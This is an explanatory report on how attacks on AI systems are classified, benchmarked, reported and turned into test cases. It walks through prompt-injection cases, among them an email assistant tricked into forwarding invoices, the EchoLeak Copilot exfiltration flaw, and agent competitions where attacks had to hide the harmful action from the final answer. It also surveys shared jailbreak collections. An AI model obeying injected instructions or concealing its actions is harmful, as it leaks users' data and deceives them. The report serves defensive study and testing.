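HarmBench, which has 18 attack methods and 510 harmful behaviours, accounts for the four bold cells in the top row. InjecAgent (1,054 cases) and AgentDojo (629 cases) test indirect injection against agents and account for the other two bold cells. Together, these three benchmarks cover at most 6 of the 24 cells. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT add no new cells.

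### One email in every scheme

The schemes classify the earlier attack on the office manager's email assistant, which forwarded her invoices to an outsider, as follows:

| Scheme | What its authors wanted to know | Where the email belongs |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | What does the attacker violate, and with what access? | Generative AI, deployment stage, privacy compromise: Indirect Prompt Injection (NISTAML.015) |
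| MITRE ATLAS | What steps did the attacker take? | LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051), then a further technique for getting the invoices out |
| OWASP | What could go wrong in this application? | Prompt injection, with sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency |
| Kiribuchi and colleagues | What technical method did the attacker use? | Prompt injection |
| MLCommons 0.7 | How does a single prompt from the user get past the safeguards? | Nowhere, because the instructions came from outside |
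| Iyer and colleagues' grid | Which target did the attacker choose, and which defence failed? | Indirect injection, under either information exfiltration or system and tool hijacking |

The OWASP entry for excessive agency would help the developer see that the assistant did not need to be allowed to send mail without approval. The ATLAS sequence would help an investigator, because the company might have detected the outgoing message even if it had missed the incoming one.

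The last row has two answers because the grid's rules allow both. The attacker wanted data, which suggests information exfiltration. But the assistant had to use its mail tool, and Iyer and colleagues classify an attack that makes the model act as hijacking rather than safety bypass. They give no equally explicit rule for choosing between hijacking and exfiltration.

This ambiguity probably explains why the grid has no leaves for information exfiltration by indirect injection. Iyer and colleagues describe this as a gap in the literature, yet they also say that two benchmarks test such attacks, and InjecAgent has a set of data-stealing cases. They most likely placed published attacks of this kind among the 45 leaves under hijacking. They classified the benchmarks by the attacker's goal, which put data theft in the exfiltration row.

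### How far to trust the coverage figure

To check the labels, Iyer and colleagues had human experts review 200 of Gemini's classifications. The experts judged 92% correct, though only 11 of 15 in the information disclosure category. Two experts also labelled 115 attacks independently, and a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, reclassified the 200 attacks with the same instructions.

| Level of detail | Agreement between two experts | Agreement between Gemini and Claude |
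|---|---|---|
| Target (4 rows) | Not reported | 94.5% |
| Cell (24) | 86.1% | 80.5% |
| Leaf (507) | 70.4% | 63.0% |

The two models put 39 of the 200 attacks in different cells. For 28 of these, they assigned the same target but different techniques, most often persuasion in one case and obfuscation in the other. A harmful request disguised as a story could fit either technique.

This much disagreement makes the small numbers in the grid unreliable, since one changed label could empty a cell with a single leaf or double its count. The concentration in safety bypass is more reliable. That row holds 74% of the leaves, and it still held most of the obfuscation, persuasion and cross-modal attacks when Claude did the labelling.

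Agreement between the models is also weaker evidence than it appears, because both had the same list of leaves and the same instructions and could make the same mistakes. The experts also differed. One accepted 92% of Gemini's labels and the other 72%, largely because the stricter expert wanted the most specific leaf available.

The researchers matched each benchmark's methods to the grid by hand from its documentation, without using Gemini's labels for the papers, so the 80.5% figure does not directly weaken the claim about benchmarks. The matching still depends on the same blurred boundaries between techniques, and they report no agreement figure for it. Moving a HarmBench method from persuasion to obfuscation would not change the benchmark's coverage, because it has several methods in both. But two of its six covered cells depend on only two or three methods each, and without them coverage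 would fall to four.

The choice of grid matters more than the labels do. The three benchmarks cover 25% of the cells, but those cells hold about 80% of the leaves and span three of the four targets and five of the six techniques. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells, since some may have few leaves only because few researchers have worked on them. That is reasonable, and a jailbreak test doesn't help a company worried about runaway computing bills. But counting cells gives the single leaf for service disruption by obfuscation the same weight as the 125 for safety bypass by obfuscation. None of these percentages measures how often attackers use each method.

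Whichever way one counts, the six benchmarks contain no tests of service disruption or attacks on model internals. Benchmarks for service disruption would need new measurements of tokens, delay and cost, because scoring only the content of answers would miss the hidden puzzles.

The audit does not rule out that such a benchmark exists. Iyer and colleagues call their result a lower bound on the gap, but 18 untested cells is an upper bound, because any benchmark they left out could only fill empty cells. *BenchOverflow*, one of the papers they cite, measures how much text plain prompts can make models produce, which is at least a start on testing service disruption.

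They also claim that the three leading benchmarks have no cells in common. HarmBench shares none with the two agent benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, but those two test the same two cells.

### Blind spots that pass from papers to tests

Taxonomists usually collect published attacks and sort them. Benchmark designers then choose attacks from the taxonomy, and other researchers use the benchmark to show that a new attack or defence works. An unpublished attack can be missing at every stage, and the test results will not show that it is missing.

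The MLCommons scheme makes this dependence a rule by including a leaf only if Maple and colleagues found at least one documented attack for it. They searched four academic databases and practitioners' lists for attacks from 2015 to 2025, and can add an attack quickly if it becomes prominent in the press or among security staff. The rule makes sense because nobody can test a category without examples. But it also limits the version 1.0 benchmark to known techniques, so a good result is evidence of resistance to those.

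A catalogue of past incidents can also miss attacks, because attackers may keep a successful method secret and victims may never notice an attack that leaves no obvious damage. Comparing catalogues can expose some omissions. In 2025 Kiribuchi and colleagues found no ATLAS entry for several attacks in the research literature, including Rowhammer, in which an attacker corrupts a model's stored parameters by rapidly accessing neighbouring memory. They also found no NIST entry for adversarial fine-tuning, which means removing a model's safeguards by training it further. MITRE has updated ATLAS several times since, so some of its gaps may have closed.

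Iyer and colleagues checked the Promptfoo database, their own collection, against the reference list of an independent survey. The database contained eight of the list's 26 relevant attack papers. The techniques in the other 18 still appeared in the taxonomy because papers in the collection cited them. This is reassuring about well-known attacks but less so about obscure ones. In a check of 13 papers, Gemini missed 9 of the 85 attacks described, all of them lesser-known methods. A rare attack is therefore more likely to be missing from the collection, and more likely to be overlooked if it is there.

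To compensate, the researchers added 106 leaves for attacks that no paper in the collection mentioned, some from other security writing and some from reasoning about threat models. In this kind of reasoning, an engineer lists everything that an assistant reads, who can write to each place, and what a malicious writer could make the assistant do. The engineer could find one of the added leaves, prompt injection through a calendar invitation, this way without having seen an example.

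The collection has no published attacks for these leaves, so it can't show how well the attacks work. The leaves also broadened the taxonomy less than you would expect from their number, because each one went into a cell that already had published attacks. The 401 leaves with published attacks occupy 19 of the 24 cells, and the full 507 occupy the same 19, leaving five empty.

Iyer and colleagues think three of the empty cells are realistic single-step attacks, and explain how one of them, data theft by indirect injection, would work. They think the other two empty cells would require an attacker to get past two defences at once. One of these two is indirect injection that makes a chatbot produce forbidden content, which is also missing from NIST's misuse class.

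## Where are past failures recorded?

Taxonomies and benchmarks can cover only the failures that somebody recorded. Suppose the office manager learns that an outsider has her invoices. Her email assistant's vendor may still have a log of what happened, and she may file a complaint. A security researcher who finds the same weakness may claim a reward for it, the vendor may publish a reference number for it, and a journalist's story about the leak may be added to a database of AI incidents.

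To reproduce a recorded failure, an engineer needs the input, the output, the context (the system prompt, retrieved documents, tools and settings such as temperature) and the exact version of the model and the software around it. Most public records lack at least one of these, and the most complete records are private.

### Logs and user reports

The best record is usually the operator's log. For the invoice leak, it could include the email with its hidden text, the summary, the request to the sending tool and all the version numbers. Outsiders can't read the log, and privacy rules or contracts may limit how long the operator keeps it and which staff can see it. The developer of an open-weight model has no log of what happens on other people's computers.

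Even a complete log doesn't show which conversations went wrong. Operators can search it with automated classifiers, which are likely to miss unfamiliar kinds of failure, or wait for complaints. The manager would probably not complain, because she got the summary she asked for. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition built around this problem, in which attackers succeeded 8,648 times. In most of its scenarios, they had to make an agent do something harmful without leaving any sign of it in the agent's final answer.

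User reports lean towards failures that users can see and dislike, such as rude answers and needless refusals. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get a forbidden answer has no reason to report the success.

A complaint also tends to stay with the company that receives it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting AI failures, including OpenAI's form for reporting harmful content. Longpre and colleagues found no provision for publishing reports made through that form or passing them to other organisations. The form has 12 to 15 fields and does not allow anonymous reports.

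### Bug bounties and flaw reports

Many software companies pay outsiders who find security flaws and report them privately, an arrangement known as a bug bounty. Others accept reports without paying and promise some protection from legal action. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. About 40% ran a bounty programme and 16% accepted reports without payment. Another 21 companies gave only a contact address, and the remaining 96, or 36%, had no public reporting channel.

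Only 48 companies mentioned AI in their policies. About half of the companies that provide models did so, while 68% of those selling data science platforms had no reporting channel. The figures run to August 2025, and companies were changing their policies quickly, with at least twenty making AI-related changes in 2024.

The records vary widely in how much detail they give. The table shows eight of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared. HackerOne and Bugcrowd run bounties for other companies, and the last three entries are public collections of AI failures.

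| Where the report goes | Fields on the form (required) | Anonymous reports? | What it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | 9–20 (5) | Yes | Vulnerabilities |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | 7 (4) | No | Vulnerabilities |
| OpenAI's content form | 12–15 (6–9) | No | Safety incidents |
| CERT/CC | 23–29 (13) | Yes | Vulnerabilities |
| MITRE ATLAS | 53 (15) | No | All incidents |
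| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | 13–19 (6) | No | Vulnerabilities and hazards |
| AI Incident Database | 19 (7) | Yes | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | 29 (7) | No | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents |

A long form gives the recipient more information, but fewer people will finish it, and its length is a poor guide to whether it has the right fields. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model, its version, how the user reached it and the user's location. Claude, for example, has several families, versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, an API or another company's product. Most forms have a field only for the model's name, or leave the other details to free text. A report that "Claude" leaked a file could therefore refer to dozens of systems.

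One failure may also affect several companies. Eight of the 12 systems have some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors or make them public. A researcher whose attack works on four chatbots has to find four forms and enter much the same information in each. Many researchers did not know the forms existed, and many jailbreaks are posted on social media instead.

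Longpre and colleagues built a tool called FLARE-AI in response. It has six required fields and asks further questions only where they are relevant. It can send one machine-readable report to several developers and databases at once. The team developed it with comments from 49 experts in 32 organisations, and had security researchers try it on flaws the researchers had already found. The team has not yet measured whether people report more failures as a result. Although FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central store, sending details of unfixed flaws to many recipients creates more places where an attacker could steal them.

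Some failures are illegal to document. For example, if an image generator produces sexual images of children, a researcher who saves one as evidence may be committing a crime. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database gave reporters any guidance on this, so the public record of these failures is likely to be especially thin.

Bounty payments also affect which failures are recorded. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programmes with public prices for AI flaws. Twenty used the same price list for AI flaws as for other flaws, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. Researchers who work for rewards will naturally look for the flaws that companies have agreed to pay for.

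### Is a jailbreak a vulnerability?

Most of the companies with a stated position don't pay for jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues counted how often policies accepted or excluded each kind of AI failure:

| Kind of failure | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
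| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but the pattern is fairly clear. Companies accept a failure when it breaks a familiar security rule, such as who may read a customer's files, but are much less willing to do so when the only result is bad text.

The companies leave jailbreaks out for several reasons. Google describes jailbreaks as affecting only the user's own session and adds that preventing all of them may be infeasible. Meta excludes failures that people cannot reproduce consistently, and OpenAI leaves jailbreaks out because some problems have no direct fix. Other companies regard jailbreaks as normal behaviour for a language model, or want evidence of a measurable effect on security.

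The argument about the user's own session works well for a customer who gets a shop's chatbot to swear, but poorly for a man who wants help breaking into his ex-partner's email, because he would harm someone outside the conversation. The argument from infeasibility is weaker as a matter of definition, since a weakness that nobody can repair is still a weakness. But it is a good reason not to offer a reward for every jailbreak, because a company could end up paying for endless rewordings of the same attack without making its product any safer.

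The argument for counting jailbreaks as vulnerabilities is that training a model to refuse certain requests creates a security control, which a jailbreak defeats. NIST's definition of a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness seems broad enough to cover that. Piao and colleagues also describe a middle position, under which a failure counts as a vulnerability if it breaks a security property, regardless of the attack method. On this view, a chatbot has a vulnerability if a prompt can make it reveal another customer's data, but not if a prompt can only make it write a rude poem.

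As a compromise, some programmes pay only for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. This makes sense because an attacker can reuse a universal jailbreak, and a developer learns more from it than from a single bad answer. Longpre and colleagues avoid the dispute by using the broader word "flaw", which covers any condition that lets someone violate a safety or security policy, written or unwritten. Whether a report counts as a "vulnerability" can determine who gets paid, but it is a poor test of which reports to keep. If a programme rejects all jailbreaks and no other channel accepts them, the company loses its record of them.

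### Online communities and public chat logs

People who find jailbreaks often post them for others to use. The best-known collection of these posts is *Do Anything Now* (Shen et al., 2023), named after a popular role-play jailbreak. It covers 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023. Twenty-eight accounts had kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. Five of the prompts succeeded 95% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days.

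A post normally includes the full prompt so that other people can copy it. It rarely includes the model's version or complete output, and people don't usually post their failed attempts.

Conversation logs that users have agreed to make public avoid some of these problems. *WildTeaming* (Jiang et al., 2024) found about 5,700 distinct groups of jailbreak tactics in such logs. Nobody had asked these users to attack the chatbot, so the logs show what people try of their own accord. However, people who know researchers will publish their conversations may avoid requests that could get them into trouble.

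Both collections are now historical. They concern chatbots without tools, while the largest recent collections concern agents and come from competitions.

### Attack competitions

Attack competitions give everyone the same targets, record every attempt and pay the winners. HackAPrompt, in 2023, collected more than 600,000 prompts against three language models. In the later LLMail-Inject, participants hid instructions in messages to a simulated email assistant, and 839 people made 208,095 distinct submissions. In 2025, Zou and colleagues reported on a contest in which more than 60,000 of 1.8 million attacks succeeded, against 22 agents in 44 scenarios.

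Dziemian and colleagues describe a successor to that competition. It ran for three weeks in late 2025 and had $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, edited code or operated a computer screen. For each scenario the organisers fixed the user's request, the harmful action and the place where the attacker could insert text, such as a message or a comment in a file. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the action. In most scenarios a language model then scored whether the agent's answer hid what had happened.

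The resulting record includes nearly everything needed to reproduce a failure, because the organisers controlled the context and knew which model each attempt reached. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though newer models have since replaced these. The rates also depend on which attempts are counted. Participants made 271,588 attempts but asked the judges to score only 67,634, so the 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts and 12.8% of those scored.

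The design makes the collected attacks unlike real-world ones. Participants could see the whole conversation in advance and knew which action to trigger, whereas a stranger emailing the manager knows neither. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-message attacks. But participants couldn't adapt an attack mid-conversation and had no reason to look for kinds of harm outside the 41 scenarios.

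A few people also contributed a large share of the successes. One person submitted all 63 nearly identical versions of the most widely useful attack, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but an attack with one changed word still counts as new. A filter trained on such data may detect only the habits of a few skilled contestants.

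The competition's partners received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models, and the government institutes in Britain and the United States received all the attacks. The public got only 95 successful attacks, about 1% of the total. All 95 had worked on Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, and on none of the closed models. This choice was reasonable, since publishing attacks that work on popular products would help criminals, but it means the public sample consists of the weaker attacks. By contrast, between 44% and 81% of the attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models.

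A recorded attack may fail when repeated, even if the record is complete. When the organisers reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, although at least half of those on the Claude and GPT models worked again.

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, the competition ran again in the first quarter of 2026 and then in April, June, July and August. A three-week public bounty has also opened for attacks on agents as companies actually deploy them. Repeating the competition regularly helps because stored attacks, and the models they worked on, often go out of date quickly.

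### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database collects reports from journalists, researchers and the public of cases in which AI systems caused harm. Its editors review each case by hand and label it. AVID focuses on weaknesses and hazards, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, monitors incidents and hazards. Longpre and colleagues define an incident as a real event that has led to harm, loss or a policy violation, and a hazard as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident.

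These collections are open to everyone, and they record who got hurt and how, which a competition cannot. They contain much less technical detail. A newspaper story about the tenant whose chatbot recommended mixing bleach with descaler would probably include the advice, but not the system prompt or the model's version. The OECD's form covers 21 of the kinds of information that Longpre and colleagues looked for, and the AI Incident Database's covers nine.

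Piao and colleagues took 1,130 incidents from the AI Incident Database, up to December 2024, and linked 320 of them to 47 vendors. Most concerned harmful or misleading content. Academic papers and company policies paid more attention to technical attacks, such as stealing a model or reading another customer's data. This difference may reflect which incidents get reported rather than researchers worrying about the wrong things. A journalist can easily show readers a chatbot's dangerous answer, while a data theft may go unnoticed.

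For the same reason, the number of incidents in a database is a poor measure of how often AI systems fail. Nobody knows how many harmful events went unreported, and a product with more users or more press attention will collect more entries even if it is safer. The databases are useful for finding a kind of harm a testing team had not thought of, and one well-documented case is enough for that.

### CVE records and the CWE-1427 class

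Ordinary software has had a shared public record of flaws for decades. Each recorded flaw gets a CVE identifier, and its record gives the product, the affected versions and usually a severity score. Many organisations can issue the identifiers, including large vendors such as Microsoft and GitLab. A second list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), covers types of mistake that can occur in many products.

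MITRE added *CWE-1427*, the entry closest to prompt injection, in November 2024 as a subtype of command injection. It applies when a product builds prompts from outside data in a way that causes the model to fail to distinguish the user's input from the developer's instructions. MITRE says another entry may fit better if the main problem is a jailbreak or, as in indirect prompt injection, a prompt built from third-party material that the product should not have trusted. So *CWE-1427* does not clearly cover the attack on the manager's assistant.

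CIRCL's *CWE-1427*, a page in a database run by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, listed 29 CVE records in this class, the newest from 11 November 2026. GCVE's *CWE-1427*, an earlier listing, had 19 records, with entries up to mid-October. The class may be growing quickly, but it's still tiny. VulnCheck, one of the many organisations that issue CVE identifiers, had published 8,311 records of all kinds in the previous 180 days.

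The recent entries concern the software around a model:

| Product | What an attacker could do | CVSS 3.1 score |
|---|---|---|
| OpsTree REMS, a monitoring tool | Read the hidden system prompt | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source program | Insert text into the prompt | 6.3 |
| GitLab, a platform for software projects | Cause commands to run under other users' names | 7.3 |
| Amazon Strands Agents Tools | Run code without the user's consent | 8.1 |
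| MoviePilot, an open-source program | Run commands on the host computer through text on a web page | 8.8 |

A flaw in an application fits the CVE system well because the product has a version number and somebody can change its code. The record for DeepSeek-Reasonix lists more than 50 affected versions and the first fixed one, with links to the exact code change and a public demonstration of the attack. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models has no such list of versions and often no fix.

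The count of 29 is also too low as a measure of prompt injection in products, because whoever files a record chooses its CWE entry, and the most famous case is filed under a different class.

### The Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could email an employee and get Copilot to send out confidential data, without the employee clicking on anything. They named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it privately to Microsoft.

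Microsoft reserved the identifier CVE-2025-32711 for the flaw on 9 April and tried a first fix that month, but found further problems in May, according to Fortune (2025). Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, date the full repair to May. Gruss, of Aim, told Fortune that five months was at the very high end for such a flaw. He said the problem was so new that it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and teach them about it. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim held back its research until the repair was complete, and both companies published on 11 June. Microsoft had no evidence that criminals had used the flaw.

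GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the formal record of this failure, contains little detail. It describes the failure in one sentence as command injection in Copilot that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. The field for the affected version contains only a dash, and the record doesn't include the email, Copilot's output or what Microsoft changed. The public knows about the mechanism because Aim chose to write it up.

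A researcher could install the old version of an ordinary program and repeat the attack. Nobody outside Microsoft can do that with Copilot, because the old version ran on Microsoft's servers and is gone. Hosted AI products generally have this problem. Microsoft can fix a flaw for every customer at once, but outsiders can't check the fix against the system that had the flaw.

The classification has also changed. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the record at Spain's national cybersecurity institute, listed it under CWE-77, the general entry for command injection. Microsoft later moved it to CWE-74, a broader entry for injection of any kind. It has never been in CWE-1427, so a search of that class misses the best-documented prompt injection in a commercial product. Microsoft's choice is defensible given MITRE's remark about indirect injection.

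Some of the automatically generated information attached to the record makes little sense for a hosted product. In November 2026, 18 months after Microsoft fixed the flaw, an automated forecast still gave a 7% chance that attackers would exploit it in the near future, higher than for about 94% of all flaws.

### Severity scores

Microsoft scored the Copilot flaw at 9.3 out of 10, and NIST scored it at 7.5. They agreed that the attack works over a network, is easy, needs no account and requires no action from the victim. Microsoft also judged that the damage extended beyond the faulty component and that the attacker could alter some data, but NIST judged that neither was true. Microsoft's score is rated "critical" and NIST's "high", so a security team that handles critical flaws first could fix this one sooner or later depending on which score it uses.

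Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, asked whether such scores are any use for attacks on language models. They chose 56 attacks from the literature, eight from each of seven types:

- jailbreaks that need access to the model's parameters
- jailbreaks that don't
- prompt injection
- evasion, which means getting past a classifier or filter
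- inference about the training data
- model extraction
- poisoning

Three language models scored each attack under CVSS, DREAD, the OWASP Risk Rating and SSVC. The researchers averaged the results and checked the models' reasoning themselves.

They then measured how much the scores varied between attacks, dividing the standard deviation by the average for numerical factors and using entropy for factors with fixed options. Entropy is zero when every attack gets the same option. If all 56 attacks were rated Network for Attack Vector, that factor would not help anyone decide which attack to deal with first. They found little variation, especially in factors with fixed options such as those in CVSS, and concluded that the field needs more flexible scores designed for language models.

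The scoring method makes this conclusion less certain. Averaging three scores tends to reduce variation by pulling extreme values towards the middle. Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested their method on nine older software flaws that already had official scores and called the results closely aligned. That is fair for CVSS, where seven of the nine matched exactly, but for SSVC at least one value was different in eight of the nine. The flaws were also public and years old, so the models may have seen the official scores in training.

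A bigger difficulty is that the study scored methods of attack, while CVSS is meant for scoring a particular flaw in a particular product. MITRE notes that the consequences of prompt injection depend entirely on the system around the model, so anyone scoring it without a product has to guess at them, and guesses about similar attacks will probably be similar. The CVSS scores for the five products in the CWE-1427 table range from 4.3 to 8.8 and rise roughly with what the attacker gains, so CVSS seems able to separate flaws in AI products when there is a product to score.

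OWASP has a project for an AI-specific score, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System. A 2025 draft for agents combined a flaw's CVSS score with a second score for features that can make an agent more dangerous, such as its autonomy, the tools it controls and any memory it keeps between sessions. Under this draft, the flaw in the manager's assistant would count as more serious if the assistant could send mail without her approval.

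The approach is less helpful for a jailbreak of a plain chatbot, which has few of those features. The harm depends on what the chatbot wrote and what someone then did with it. A jailbreak that produces weapon instructions would need a very different score from one that produces a rude poem, but neither a list of agent features nor the standard CVSS factors would separate them.

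## How does a recorded failure become a test case?

A failure record becomes a test case once someone can rerun it and tell whether the new result is right. An invented, harmless failure can show the steps from record to test case.

An online shop lets customers return unopened goods within 30 days, but takes back opened earphones only if they are faulty. Its chat assistant, which runs on a language model, can look up orders and search the policy pages. A customer complains about a late parcel for most of a twelve-message conversation, then mentions that he has opened his new earphones and doesn't like them. The assistant tells him to send them back for a full refund. The returns desk refuses, and he complains. He only wanted an answer, so the conversation was a bad input but not an adversarial one.

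### Capturing the context

The customer's screenshot shows little besides the assistant's promise. The engineer who investigates should quickly save the model's version and the rest of the context, especially the policy passages that the search returned. If a colleague corrects a policy page before those passages are saved, nobody will be able to tell whether the assistant misread the page or accurately repeated a mistake on it.

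Software testers have long recorded what they need to reproduce a failure. ClusterFuzz, for example, is Google's system for running fuzzers on programs around the clock. According to Google's *Fixing a bug*, each ClusterFuzz report links to the input that caused the crash and the build that crashed. It also shows the command line and any important environment variables, because the crash may not happen again without them.

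Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe a record format for AI failures that Microsoft's red team developed. The refund case fits it like this:

| Field | What it records | The refund case |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test | The chat assistant, with its order lookup and policy search |
| Actor | The kind of person whose behaviour the testers imitate | An ordinary customer |
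| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages of the attack, the methods used and the steps to repeat it | A long complaint about delivery, then a remark about opened earphones |
| Weakness | What made the failure possible | Unknown so far |
| Impact | The harm that followed | A false promise and an angry customer |

The actor can be a scammer or a typical chatbot user, since the team imitates both and the format does not assume bad intent. The format therefore suits the refund case, which has no attacker.

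The weakness field is the hardest to fill in. In two of the published examples, a jailbreak hidden in an image and an automated phone scam, the only weakness listed is the model's insufficient safety training. That is probably true, but it is little help in fixing the problem. The format also has no separate fields for the model's output, its settings or how often the failure occurs, so a team that adopts the format should add them.

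The records in *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) fill some of these gaps. The system, from Fastino Labs, retrains small language models after failures. Each record holds the input, the model's output, a corrected output, a pass or fail verdict and the reason for the verdict. It also names the judge and the criteria the judge applied. The corrected output is particularly useful because somebody has to write down what the assistant should have told the customer.

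### Confirming the failure

The returns desk has already confirmed the refund failure by checking the conversation against the policy. If the shop wants to find similar failures in its logs, it will probably have a language model judge the replies first, since nobody can read them all. Most of the model's flags are likely to be wrong.

Suppose that 0.5% of the assistant's replies are real failures, and that the judge catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the good replies. Out of 100,000 replies, 500 are real failures and the judge flags 450 of them. It also flags 4,975 of the 99,500 good replies. Only 450 of its 5,425 flags are correct, or about 8%. In general, the share of correct flags is

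p · r ÷ (p · r + (1 − p) · a)

where p is the share of replies that are real failures, r is the share of failures that the judge catches (its recall) and a is the share of good replies that it wrongly flags.

Catching every failure would raise the share of correct flags only from 8% to 9%, while cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% would raise it to 31%. The shop could also search only the conversations about opened goods. If 5% of those contain a failure, about half of the flags will be correct, even with the same judge.

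In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) measured how often human reviewers confirmed failures flagged by judge models. They took 97 requests that a model ought to refuse, used software to reword them into 1,836 variants, and sent both sets to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Three judge models voted on each reply and flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original request but seemed to comply with a variant. Three researchers read all 312 and confirmed 19, or 6.1%.

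The result is close to the calculated 8%, but the causes were different. In 159 of the 312 cases, the rewording had changed the request so much that it no longer had the same harmful purpose, so answering it was not the failure the judges had reported. In another 65, the researchers found the purpose unclear or could not agree on it. They then examined the replies in the 135 cases where the purpose had survived or was unclear, and decided that 94 did not really comply.

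The human labels are not perfect either. The three researchers' agreement on these cases was 0.557, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. They also read only the cases the judges flagged, so nobody knows how many real failures the judges missed.

Repeating a test does not correct a judge's errors. When Moshood and colleagues ran the 312 flagged prompts four more times, the judges again classed about 80% of the replies as compliant. But a judge that misreads a type of reply will misread it every time, so repeated tests can give the same wrong result.

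Google's developer guide *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI* recommends that people check the labels an automatic classifier assigns with low confidence. This takes little of reviewers' time, but it misses the mistakes the classifier makes with high confidence. Reading a small random sample of the other replies would catch some of those.

### Reproducing it

The engineer now tries to reproduce the assistant's mistake. She keeps the earlier messages and replies exactly as logged and has the model generate only the final reply. In all 20 attempts, the model states the policy correctly.

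This tells her very little. If the assistant makes the false promise on 2% of attempts, the chance that 20 attempts all pass is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, she needs n attempts, where

1 − 0.98ⁿ ≥ 0.95, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

or 149 attempts. The number rises quickly for rarer failures:

| True failure rate | Chance that 20 attempts all pass | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
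|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 2% | 67% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 90% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that the model and its settings have not changed since the failure. If the shop's supplier has since replaced the model, even thousands of attempts may not reproduce the mistake.

Suppose she makes 300 attempts and gets six false promises. Her best estimate of the failure rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 4%. She should record "6 of 300", not just "reproduced", so that she can compare failure rates after the repair.

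ClusterFuzz has a stricter rule. Google says a test case is not treated as important unless it reproduces reliably or the same crash occurs very often. This makes sense for ordinary programs, where most useful crashes happen every time, but it would discard most failures of a language model. If 10,000 customers a month were in this customer's position, a 2% failure rate would mean 200 false promises a month. The way ClusterFuzz closes bugs for frequent crashes without a reliable test case suits the shop better. It monitors the crash statistics and closes the bug after two weeks without the crash. The shop could likewise monitor its logs for false promises after a repair.

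### Reducing it to what matters

The saved conversation contains a tracking number, a complaint about the courier and a remark about the customer's sister's birthday. Most of this probably has nothing to do with the failure. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, describe the conflict between two needs. A bug report should be as specific as possible so that an engineer can recreate the failure, while a test case should be as simple as possible so that it covers many situations. Their method, delta debugging, gets from one to the other automatically by repeating a loop:

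1. Split the failing input into two parts and test each part alone. If one still fails, keep it, discard the other and start again.
2. If no part fails alone, remove each part in turn and test what remains. If a remainder still fails, keep it and continue with that.
3. If no remainder fails either, split the input into twice as many smaller parts and repeat the tests.
4. Stop when every part is a single unit and removing any one of them makes the failure disappear.

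Zeller and Hildebrandt call the result 1-minimal. A shorter failing input may exist, because removing two units together might leave something that still fails, but checking every combination would take far too long. The loop needs at most n² + 3n tests for n units. For twelve units, that is 180 tests, though it can take as few as seven when a single unit causes the failure.

They tried the method on Mozilla, a web browser that crashed when a user printed a certain page. A program replayed parts of the user's recorded session to see which ones still caused the crash. In 82 tests, it cut 95 user actions to three: opening the print dialog, pressing the mouse button on "Print" and releasing it. Another 57 tests cut the page from 896 lines to one. The process took 35 minutes on a computer of the time.

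For the refund case, each customer message and its reply can be one unit. Suppose the loop leaves two of the twelve units. In the first, the assistant apologises for the late parcel and offers to put things right. In the second, the customer mentions the earphones. If either is removed, the assistant answers correctly. That suggests the apology plays a part, which would have been hard to guess from the screenshot.

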